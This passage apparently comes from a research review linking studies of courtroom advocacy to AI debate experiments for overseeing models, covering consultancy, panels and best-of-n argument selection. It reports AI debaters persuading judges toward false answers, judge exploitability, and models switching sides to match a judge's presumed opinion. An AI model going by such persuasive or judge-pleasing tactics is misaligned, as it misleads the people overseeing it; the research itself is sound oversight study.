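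Among 7,164 defendants, having a public defender rather than an appointed lawyer lowered the chance of conviction by 6.4%, or about 4 percentage points. It also lowered the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the expected length of imprisonment by 10%. In a smaller comparison of the same kind, Anderson and Heaton looked at 89 murder cases in which one defendant had a public defender and another had an appointed lawyer. Of the public defenders' clients, 25 were acquitted of every charge, compared with 16 of the appointed lawyers' clients.

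Shem-Tov's study comes closest of the court studies to holding the evidence fixed, because the co-defendants were accused of the same crime and about 95% of them started out before the same judge. But the evidence can still differ between co-defendants, such as the person who held the gun and the one who drove the car. Co-defendants can also blame each other, so one client's gain may partly come at the other's expense.

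Public defenders and appointed lawyers differ in pay, support and working habits as well as ability, so differences in their results may not reflect ability alone. Abrams and Yoon avoided this problem by comparing 76 public defenders in the same Las Vegas office, which assigned lawyers to hearing dates before anyone knew which cases would be heard on those dates. Of the 11,866 felony cases they studied, 39% ended in jail or prison. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for a lawyer at the 90th percentile of the office than for one at the 10th.

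Some of that gap is luck. Each lawyer handled about 156 cases, and with that caseload, 76 equally good lawyers would differ by about 10 points between the same percentiles by chance. Abrams and Yoon's tests rule out chance as the whole explanation. But if the 14 points is the raw gap, the gap without luck is probably closer to 10.

In *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) studied 180 appointed lawyers and 20,895 charges in Travis County, Texas, where a rotating list assigns lawyers to minor criminal cases. They scored each lawyer by how often charges ended in dismissal or acquittal. They corrected directly for luck by pulling each score toward the average, most strongly for lawyers with few cases. The base rate of dismissal was 53%. A lawyer one standard deviation better than average raised the chance of dismissal by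 2.4 percentage points, and moving from the 10th percentile of lawyers to the 90th raised it by 6 points.

The two studies differ on whether experience helps. In Las Vegas, ten more years in the office shortened the average sentence by 17%. In Travis County, the better lawyers were slightly less experienced and were less likely to have attended a top-20 law school. Mikdash and colleagues suspect that this reflects who accepts court appointments. A lawyer with thirty years' experience and plenty of private clients has little reason to take them, so the veterans on the list may not be typical.

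Experience, law school and race together explained only 8% of the differences in quality among the Travis County lawyers, and Abrams and Yoon found no significant effect of law school either. In the economic models, a judge who knows how much stronger one side is can correct for the difference. A real judge who tried to do this from the lawyers' credentials would have little useful information.

### What the gaps imply about wrong verdicts

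These studies all record how often the defense gets what it wants, which is a measure of persuasiveness. Drawing any conclusion about accuracy from them requires a further step.

Suppose that courts hear the same mix of cases with two kinds of defense lawyer, and convict at rates p₁ and p₂. Let q be the share of defendants whom the courts ought to convict. A court that convicts more than q must be convicting some people wrongly, and a court that convicts fewer must be acquitting some wrongly. The two error rates, e₁ and e₂, are therefore at least |p₁ − q| and |p₂ − q|. Wherever q lies, those two distances add up to at least the distance between p₁ and p₂:

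e₁ + e₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, Fischman derives limits of this kind for judges who receive cases at random, and the same reasoning applies to lawyers.

In Philadelphia, the murder conviction rates by initial assignment were 56.5% and 54.3%, so the error rates of the two assigned groups must add up to at least 2.2 points. The estimated effect of actually having a public defender implies a larger minimum. If 56.5% of appointed lawyers' clients are convicted, compared with 45.5% of similar clients of public defenders, the two error rates add up to at least 11 points. But the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 0 to 22 points, so the true minimum could be negligible. The same calculation for San Francisco gives a minimum of about 4 points.

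The bound does not show which lawyers' cases contain the errors. If 45.5% of the Philadelphia defendants deserved a murder conviction, courts may have reached the right verdict for every public defender's client and wrongly convicted 11% of the appointed lawyers' clients. If 56.5% deserved one, courts may have reached the right verdict for every appointed lawyer's client and wrongly spared 11% of the public defenders' clients. The gap could therefore mean that better advocates help courts reach the right verdict or that they help clients avoid convictions they deserve.

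*On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* (Spencer, 2007) explains that telling correct verdicts from wrongful ones requires a second rating of each case, such as the judge's view of the correct verdict in a jury trial. Conviction rates alone don't include this second rating. Researchers who test AI debate mostly avoid the problem by using questions with known answers.

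These studies compare different defense lawyers while leaving the prosecution as it was. Philadelphia's public defenders may have made the two sides more equal, if appointed lawyers were weaker than the prosecutors, or given the defense an advantage, if the sides were already equal. The records don't show which happened, or what would happen if both sides' lawyers improved together.

The true number of errors may be far above the minimum, because two conviction rates can match while the verdicts differ. Fischman gives the example of two judges who each favor the plaintiff half the time. They might agree on every case or on none. *Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, gets a tighter estimate by using the fact that such cases pass through several stages. It finds that decision-makers would disagree in at least 17% of appeals, two and a half times the minimum that existing methods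 give.

But this minimum is too high if some cases have no single right answer, because the two verdicts in such a case can differ without either being wrong. If a share d of the cases is like this, the error rates need only add up to |p₁ − p₂| − d. Many killings fall near the line between murder and manslaughter, and if either verdict would have been right in 11% of the Philadelphia cases, the gap would not be evidence of error.

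The bound applies even less well to sentences, because sentencing leaves room for judgment and two different sentences may both be acceptable for the same case. If the law settled exactly who should get life in prison, the 16-point effect on life sentences would imply error rates adding up to at least 16 points.

Plea bargains also make it hard to treat differences between lawyers as evidence about persuading a judge or jury. Public defenders' clients were much more likely than other defendants to plead guilty, but about as likely to be convicted of something. Anderson and Heaton interpret this as public defenders persuading more clients to admit to a lesser charge, which spared them a murder conviction and a life sentence. A murderer who pleads guilty to manslaughter has received the wrong verdict in one sense, but no judge or jury was misled. The prosecutor gave up the chance of a more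 serious conviction in exchange for a guaranteed one. In Las Vegas, far fewer than 5% of felony cases went to trial, so nearly all of the differences between lawyers there arose without a jury verdict.

### Preparation and rhetoric

A lawyer can change the result by finding evidence and testing it before trial, or by presenting the same evidence more convincingly. Economic models generally predict that finding and testing evidence helps the court if both sides do it. More convincing presentation is closer to what worries people about debaters optimized to win.

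Anderson and Heaton interviewed three judges, four current or recent public defenders and thirteen appointed lawyers about the reasons for the gap in Philadelphia. Most of the explanations concerned preparation. Appointed lawyers received a flat fee for preparing a case, $1,333 if it ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial. They also earned up to $400 for each day in court, so they had a financial reason to go to trial but not to spend more time preparing for it. Lawyers in federal death penalty trials spend an average of 1,889 hours on a case, and at Philadelphia's rates, that much work would have paid just over $2 an hour.

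Public defenders worked on every murder case in pairs, with investigators and with specialists who researched the client's life for evidence that might justify a lighter sentence. Their office could hire experts from its own budget, while appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for the money, and judges sometimes refused. A lawyer interviewed for an earlier study of Philadelphia said the courts would often pay $500 for an expert, but any good medical expert charged at least $2,500 a day.

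Some interviewees thought the appointed lawyers were at least as good at trial as the public defenders, but even they conceded that the fees made it irrational to spend much time on preparation. If they were right about the lawyers' trial skills, the appointed lawyers got worse results without being any worse in court.

One appointed lawyer described "defense lawyer syndrome," in which lawyers come to believe their case is stronger than it is. Colleagues can correct this by examining the theory of the case as it develops, but most appointed lawyers worked alone. Public defenders also spent far more time with their clients, which helped them persuade clients to accept good plea offers. Some of the persuasion that mattered was therefore aimed at the client rather than the court.

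The interviews are weak evidence about causes, since there were only twenty and the researchers found people by asking earlier interviewees for names. Anderson had also worked for the Defender Association, which runs the public defender's office, though in its unit for federal death penalty appeals. But the explanation fits the records Anderson and Heaton reviewed from forty death penalty cases in which courts had ruled a Philadelphia lawyer's work inadequate. Failure to prepare was a recurring reason for those rulings.

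Evidence on pay points the same way. Anderson and Heaton cite Iyengar's study of federal courts, where appointed lawyers are paid by the hour. Public defenders there reduced sentences by 16%, about half the 31% reduction in average sentences in Philadelphia. Mikdash and colleagues cite Landon (2024), who found that after a statewide cut in appointed lawyers' hourly pay, dismissals fell by 5.5% and jail or prison sentences became 6.5% more likely. Lower pay shouldn't make lawyers worse speakers, but it gives them a reason to do less work. The cut may also have driven away some of the better lawyers, so its effects can't be attributed to effort alone.

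The findings from Travis County are harder to attribute to preparation alone. A lawyer one standard deviation above average there raised the dismissal rate by 4 points for Black defendants and 2 points for white defendants. Mikdash and colleagues compared the top tenth of lawyers with the rest and found no sign that the top lawyers filed more motions for Black clients or took more of their cases to trial. The extra benefit for Black defendants came from dismissals before trial, mostly on charges that are hard to prove, such as those that depend on the defendant's intent. For those charges, a top lawyer raised the dismissal rate by 15 points more for Black defendants than for white ones. For charges with clear physical or documentary evidence, such as driving without a valid license, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

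Mikdash and colleagues attribute this to skill in dealing with prosecutors. That is a form of persuasion, but prosecutors know the case file and have an interest in resisting. The measures of effort are crude, since a lawyer can spend days investigating without filing a motion. Still, the pattern suggests that the advocate matters most where the evidence is open to dispute.

None of these studies measures presentation by itself, so the court records don't show how much of a good trial lawyer's advantage comes from delivery. Measuring that would require lawyers of different ability to argue the same case, with identical witnesses and exhibits, before comparable juries. The closest evidence is the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which rhetorical tactics changed verdicts about as much as some of these lawyers did, but that experiment used preselected written debates between AI systems.

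### Paying for better experts

A better-funded side can pay for expert witnesses. In *Expert Asymmetry* (2026), Callister, Granato and Pang studied them in securities class actions, where shareholders jointly sue a company for misleading them. Each side usually hires an economist to estimate how much the company's statements moved its share price, after allowing for wider market movements.

The two sides have different incentives to spend on experts. The shareholders' law firm pays the experts in advance, recovers the money only if the case succeeds, and typically keeps about 25% of a settlement. The company bears the whole cost of a settlement, directly or through higher insurance premiums. Suppose another $100,000 of expert work would shift the expected settlement by $150,000 in favor of whichever side pays for it. The company would gain $50,000 by paying. The shareholders' firm would expect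 only $37,500 in extra fees, and if it had an even chance of recovering its costs, the work would cost it $50,000 on average, so it would not pay even though its clients would benefit.

Callister and colleagues searched the records of every such lawsuit filed from 2008 to 2018 that got past the first motion to dismiss, and found 1,289 appearances by experts. The companies' economists charged an average of $1,149 an hour, compared with $839 for the shareholders'. The published article gives the difference as at least 36%, because some of the companies' experts also receive a share of their consulting firm's billings. The companies' experts were more likely to have doctorates and to come from highly ranked universities.

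Experts also rarely changed sides. Of 140 who appeared at least twice, 89% worked only for shareholders or only for companies. One consulting firm appeared 181 times for companies and never for shareholders. Experts may drift toward the side that hires them, as Murrie and co-authors found among forensic experts, or lawyers may rehire experts whose views already suit them.

As in the unequal-search example, a court that takes the experts' evidence at face value may come to favor the companies. Callister and colleagues argue that the imbalance in spending is probably unavoidable in class actions under an adversarial system, and that it gives courts a new reason to adopt inquisitorial methods. They want American judges to make more use of Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a court appoint its own expert. In a review for Jotwell, a site on legal scholarship, Sergio Campos calls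 the suggestion intriguing but doubts it is necessary, since there may be other ways to align lawyers' interests with those of their clients.

The study measures what experts cost and where they trained, but does not show whether the more expensive ones win or are right more often. A higher fee may pay for more careful analysis, which would help the court, or only for prestige. The case for court-appointed experts is stronger if the fee mostly pays for prestige, because judges would then be giving weight to something that has little to do with the evidence. If it pays for better analysis, a court that relied only on its own expert would lose some of that work, though Rule 706 still lets the parties call their own experts.

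## Debate experiments in which arguments were not optimized

In most experiments on AI debate, unlike in court, researchers can count how many verdicts are correct. In the simplest experiments, the debaters try to win, but nobody selects their most persuasive arguments or trains them on verdicts. The results show whether the true side has an advantage before selection or training, which could then increase that advantage or destroy it.

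The earliest tests, which used human judges, had conflicting results. In 2022, Parrish and co-authors found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that skilled human debaters, who could read a story hidden from the judge, helped judges answer more accurately than a lone consultant did. Later experiments mostly use AI debaters.

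### People judging disputed facts

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested debate on people who already had strong opinions. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, using reference sources it was given. The judges answered before and after three rounds in which they could ask questions.

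| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasize that debate beat consultancy by 15 points among people with mainstream views. Among skeptics the difference was only 5 points, which could be chance. But debate raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy was larger in the mainstream group because consultancy made that group less accurate and the skeptics more accurate.

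Judges' accuracy in the consultancy sessions also depended heavily on which side the consultant took. When the consultant defended the true answer, the share of correct judges rose from 62% to 84%. When the consultant defended the false answer, it fell from 61% to 37%, which means the consultant still won 63% of the time.

Judges were overconfident in both protocols, but less so after a debate. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.23 after debate and 0.34 after consultancy. Always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

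Carro and colleagues chose subjects that most people have weaker opinions about, such as supersonic aircraft, bioprinted organs and nuclear fusion. In one debate, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and that the ban held back an existing market. The false one is that the government funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, and each participant saw only one debate.

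Of the 507 participants, 92 judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The 16-point gain probably overstates debate's effect, because the debate group started unusually low. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. One, with 127 people, went from 52.0% to 63.0%, and the other, with 105, went from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own. Across all 324 people who read a debate on their question, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. After reading the debate, 58 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 25 switched from right to wrong, a split that would rarely occur by chance. The consultancy group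 is too small to establish that people are more accurate after a debate than after a consultation.

Carro and colleagues also asked participants beforehand what they believed about the general subject. In the group of 92, people with a wrong general belief (for example, that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft) went from 20% correct to 44%, while people with the right one went from 62% to 70%. Debate seems to have helped the misinformed people more, but most of them still chose the wrong answer.

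### A critic for code, logic and mathematics

In those experiments, the debaters knew facts that the judges did not. Elasky and colleagues instead tested a gap in reasoning ability by having weaker models judge answers to 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule that transforms one grid into another. In debate, the critic decided whether to agree with the proposer's answer and explained why, and both then made further speeches. In consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer.

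Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added more than 700 competition mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post updated in June 2026. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in percent.

| Task | Debater and judge | Judge sees only the answer | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
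| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, debate's advantage for the larger Qwen pair on code fell to 7 points because the judge did better under consultancy.

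In mathematics, debate also beat consultancy by 6 points for the gpt-oss pair. But the gpt-oss judge did just as well when it saw only the answer, so the gap came from consultancy hurting the judge rather than debate helping it. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, did 5 points worse with debate than with the answer alone.

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the three pairings that gained on code and logic, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower under debate than under consultancy, while the share of correct answers they rejected was about the same. On a programming problem, for example, the critic could offer an input that made the program fail, and the judge could then check it.

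Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better, and the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge alone.

Those two judges also checked less for themselves once a critic had spoken. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself 82% of the time under consultancy and 31% under debate. The judges in the successful pairings did so in at least 91% of debates. Because the same two pairings had both weak critics and passive judges, the experiment can't show which prevented a gain.

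A stronger judge gains less from debate. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the model that played the debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy on code shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Scores under debate barely changed, but the new judge was much better at assessing answers without a critic.

The blog post also reports that, for the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall (a measure of how many cases it gets right) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is mostly accepting what the critic says without checking it. Their review of how often judges check the work doesn't rule this out, because its figures cover only correct verdicts.

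Deferring to the critic is fairly safe if the critic is trying to be right, and this critic was free to agree with the proposer. A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the setup was a grader with extra help and did not test adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their protocol isn't adversarial. The same reader suspected that macro-F1 makes debate look better than it is, because judges who accept and reject about equally often score higher on it. Elasky and colleagues replied that debate had raised ordinary accuracy by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairings on code and logic.

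Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict in the successful pairings. A judge who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement agreed with one who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Few of these cases seem to have resembled Irving and colleagues' vacation example, in which the decisive fact emerges only after several replies.

Mistakes in an answer key can make debate look worse than it is. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of supposedly wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to the benchmark, where they found flaws in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both endpoints, so January 1 to January 10 should give ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters gave ten and the judge agreed, which counted as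 an error.

### AI judges who already know the facts

Carro and colleagues also showed their debates about science and technology to AI judges, most of which already knew most of the answers.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
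| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse under consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%, so having an opponent made little difference for that judge.

The small models' losses came mainly from the order of the arguments. The debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, and each judge saw every debate in both orders. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. Gemma's figures were 68% and 27%. Averaging over both orders only hides this bias, and Gemma's verdicts still depended more on the order than on the truth.

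By contrast, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favored the second debater in nearly every pairing of models. The second debater could read the first one's argument before replying. This may have given it a real advantage, but the study can't separate that from a simple preference for whoever speaks last.

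Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to hold a false general belief so that they would start out wrong. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. The researchers told these judges both to stay in character and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so the figures may partly measure how each model resolved that conflict.

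Rahman and colleagues got better results from AI judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates about COVID-19, about as often as people were. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when each judge took on the background and beliefs of one of the human participants and the debaters knew this. Debate also beat consultancy for every type of judge they tested. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why models that already knew the answers gained so little.

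### Panels of judges

Several judges might make up for one another's mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested this after their human experiments by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. By majority vote, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterward. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterward, the highest figure for any human protocol in the study.

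Voting alone would produce most of the advantage over single judges. If three judges make independent mistakes and each is right 58.6% of the time, the majority will be right 63% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence improves the result by a further two groups out of 72.

Discussion did not make the human judges more accurate. After 127 people talked in small groups for up to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

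AI panels gained less from voting. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 either true or false general beliefs and found no significant improvement from debate in panels of three or seven. Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Without that requirement, copies in the minority were still three times as likely as those in the majority to change their answer, and they gave up correct answers somewhat more often than wrong ones.

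Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell slightly, from 51% to 48%. This fits the suggestion by Voudouris and co-authors that juries work better when their members make different mistakes. But the judges on the mixed panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not be what caused the difference.

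### Arguing for what a model believes

Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is about what debaters believe as well as what is true. A debater who believes a false answer isn't lying and may defend it just as well as an honest opponent defends the true one. Carro and colleagues (2025) therefore used 145 questions of morality and opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked four models each question several times in different wordings and kept only the questions on which every model's answer was stable. The models then debated, defending both the answers they had given and the opposite ones.

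All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own answers. But when GPT-5-chat compared two arguments by the same model on the same question, without being told which answer was the model's own, it usually rated the argument against that answer as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position you don't hold takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people.

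Another explanation is that the judge often agreed with the debaters from the start. Suppose a judge ignores the arguments and shares a debater's opinion on 70% of the questions. The debater will then win 70% of the time when it defends its own opinions and 30% when it argues against them. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time in the debates with simultaneous arguments, whichever models were debating. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that its prior beliefs probably played a substantial role. The higher win rates are therefore weak evidence that models argue better when they are sincere, and the quality ratings suggest the opposite.

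Before some debates, Carro and colleagues let a model choose its side and described a judge who would probably disagree with the model's opinion. All four models switched to the judge's presumed side much more often than when they knew nothing about the judge. The 2018 design also lets debaters choose what to argue, so a debater that expects the judge to be biased may choose the answer the judge already prefers.

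### How large the true side's lead is

The two experiments with human judges suggest that the true side had a lead of roughly 55 to 70 Elo points. The judges' final accuracies, 70% and 59%, partly reflect what they believed beforehand, but comparing the odds of a correct answer before and after the debate removes most of that influence. Debate multiplied the odds by about 1.4 in Rahman and colleagues' study and by 1.5 in Carro and colleagues'. A judge who started at 50% would then reach 58% to 60%, which corresponds to the estimated lead.

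Selecting the most persuasive arguments could easily erase a lead that small. In the two-sided model of best-of-n, if both sides' arguments vary equally, a 59% win rate means that the average argument for the true side is about 0.3 standard deviations better than the average argument for the false side. With n = 16, that lead disappears if the false side's arguments vary about a fifth more than the true side's.

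The effect of debate on AI judges ranged from a clear gain to a large loss, so there is no comparable figure for them. Elasky and colleagues measured larger gains on code and logic than those for human judges, but these gains came from hearing a critic who was free to agree with the proposer, and no debater had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

Some of the true side's lead may also come from the debaters' training. Companies train commercial models to be honest, which may make them argue badly for claims they know are false. Carro and colleagues worried that their debaters would drift toward the same position, so they required each one to keep to its assigned view of the general subject and forbade it to concede. Training that rewards only winning could remove any remaining reluctance to argue for false claims, which would reduce the true side's lead.

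## Debate experiments with best-of-n and other search

Since 2024, researchers have used search, mostly best-of-n, to choose both debaters' most persuasive arguments and tested how this affects the true side's small lead. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge could see the whole problem and the dispute was about reasoning, the same researchers and others found little or no improvement.

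### Sixteen arguments about a science-fiction story

The first large test, by Khan and colleagues in 2024, used models that are now several generations old. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and covered science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. Two debaters who had read the story argued before a judge who hadn't, one for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one.

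Each debate lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. A consultant had 300 words per round, so no transcript exceeded 900 words under either protocol. These limits mattered because the AI judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. Software verified debaters' quotations, as in Michael and colleagues' experiments, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

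For best-of-n, a debater wrote up to 32 versions of its argument in each round. GPT-4-Turbo, which also couldn't see the story, read each version next to a stock reply from the opponent ("My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong") and estimated how likely the debater's answer was to be correct. The debater used the version with the highest estimate. In one debate, the debater had to argue that a story's narrator didn't consider a character named Gorb a hero. A version that quoted the narrator calling off a conversation with Gorb scored 99.98%, while another scored 95%.

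Khan and colleagues also tried critique-and-refinement. A second model that had read the story wrote several critiques of an argument, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote the argument using that critique. This made debaters more persuasive, but best-of-n worked better for the same number of model calls.

With best-of-16 on both sides, debate clearly beat consultancy.

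| | AI judge (GPT-4-Turbo) | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the question | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a judge that knew nothing about the story and one that had read it.

Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to their accuracy, and it made AI judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions let judges steer the debate toward whatever they are most unsure about. But in Block and co-authors' trials, judges' questions helped most when the opponent did not know what to ask. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, both debaters had read the story, so they may have known what to ask each other.

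The researchers read every transcript in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the debater with the right answer chose its quotations badly, often missing a line that would have settled the question. In 74% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

A majority vote of several AI verdicts cut the error rate in debate by 19% but made consultancy slightly worse, which suggests the judge's mistakes in consultancy were more consistent.

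### More persuasive debaters and more accurate verdicts

To test whether persuasiveness helps the judge, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of best-of-n and critique-and-refinement. Each debater faced four opponents and argued both sides of 291 questions. All debaters tended to do better when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, judge accuracy rose with the debater's rating. This result held for three different AI judges.

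Much of this pattern comes from comparing different models. The underlying model affected the ratings more than anything else, and GPT-4-Turbo may help the judge more than GPT-3.5 because it understands the story better. In an appendix, Khan and colleagues tested selection more narrowly by looking only at GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 with different values of n. Judge accuracy still rose with persuasiveness. Best-of-4 raised Claude 2.1's rating by 79 points, enough to beat the version without selection about 61% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving after n = 16, but this may not be a natural limit, because the researchers had also made its writing more random for n = 32.

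The evidence from human judges is weaker. They were less accurate with debates by GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 than with debates by GPT-4 models, which suggests that a better model helps. But their accuracy was almost the same for the two weaker debaters, whose ratings from AI judges were 139 points apart, so people and AI judges seem to find different things persuasive. In trials of GPT-4 models with selection ranging from none to best-of-16, human accuracy stayed between 86% and 92%. The questions and other settings changed between trials, so these figures can't show whether selection had a small effect.

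When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Base choose the best-of-n arguments instead of GPT-4-Turbo, the judge model, verdicts became less accurate. This is some evidence against judge hacking at these values of n, because accuracy should have risen if best-of-n had mainly selected arguments that exploited GPT-4-Turbo's weaknesses as a judge. However, GPT-4-Base so strongly preferred the first answer it saw that it may just have chosen worse arguments.

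Another result seems to conflict with the two-sided model of best-of-n, in which selection helps the side whose arguments vary more. The estimated chance of winning varied much more among arguments for the wrong answer than among arguments for the right one, but the right side still gained more. Probabilities near 100% can hide large differences in odds. The two arguments about Gorb differ by only 5 percentage points, but their odds of winning are about 6,500 to 1 and 20 to 1. Arguments for the right answer may therefore have varied more than the probabilities suggest. Using the stock reply also can't measure how well an argument will hold up against a real opponent.

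### Why better consultants made verdicts worse

As consultants became more persuasive, judge accuracy fell. Best-of-n helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already defend correct answers well, so best-of-n has more room to improve their defense of incorrect ones.

Part of the decline follows from arithmetic. Each consultant defends the right answer half the time. If the judge sides with the consultant in a share w of all cases, where w is at least half, accuracy is highest when the judge accepts every right answer and makes all of its rejections among the wrong ones. Accuracy then equals

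1.5 − w.

If a consultant wins 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy can be at most 60%, and if the consultant always wins, it can be at most 50%. Debate has no such limit, because one debater wins whenever the other loses.

The contrast between the protocols depends on how gullible the judge is. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael called the AI judge in this experiment far too exploitable, since it believed the lone consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that had learned to distrust consultants might not have become less accurate as they improved.

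Researchers in NYU's Alignment Research Group trained GPT-4-Turbo to be a better-calibrated judge, so that its stated confidence more closely matched how often it was right. They varied the debaters' skill by using different models, fine-tuning and best-of-n. In preliminary experiments, judge accuracy rose with debater skill, but it rose similarly in comparison protocols without debate's distinctive features. Better advocates may therefore help a well-calibrated judge even without an exchange between opponents.

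*Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a small replication by Fleming, tested debate without best-of-n selection. It used Khan and colleagues' code, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role, on 40 questions with n set to 1. The judge was right 82.5% of the time after a debate and 40% with no help. After consultancy, the judge was right 97.5% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 32.5% when it argued for the wrong one, an average of 65%. The judge clearly benefited from debate even without optimized debaters. But with so few questions, the debate figure has a standard error of about 6 points, which is too large to show whether best-of-16 would have improved accuracy.

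### When the judge can see the whole problem

Khan and colleagues had less success with debate when there was no information gap between the debaters and the judge. They tested GPT-4 as both debater and judge on ten sets of questions that the judge could read in full. On all but one set, debate did worse than the best method of having the model answer directly. They also tried Claude 2 as a weaker judge of GPT-4 debaters, and debate didn't help there either. They suspected that the judge was too poor at weighing arguments.

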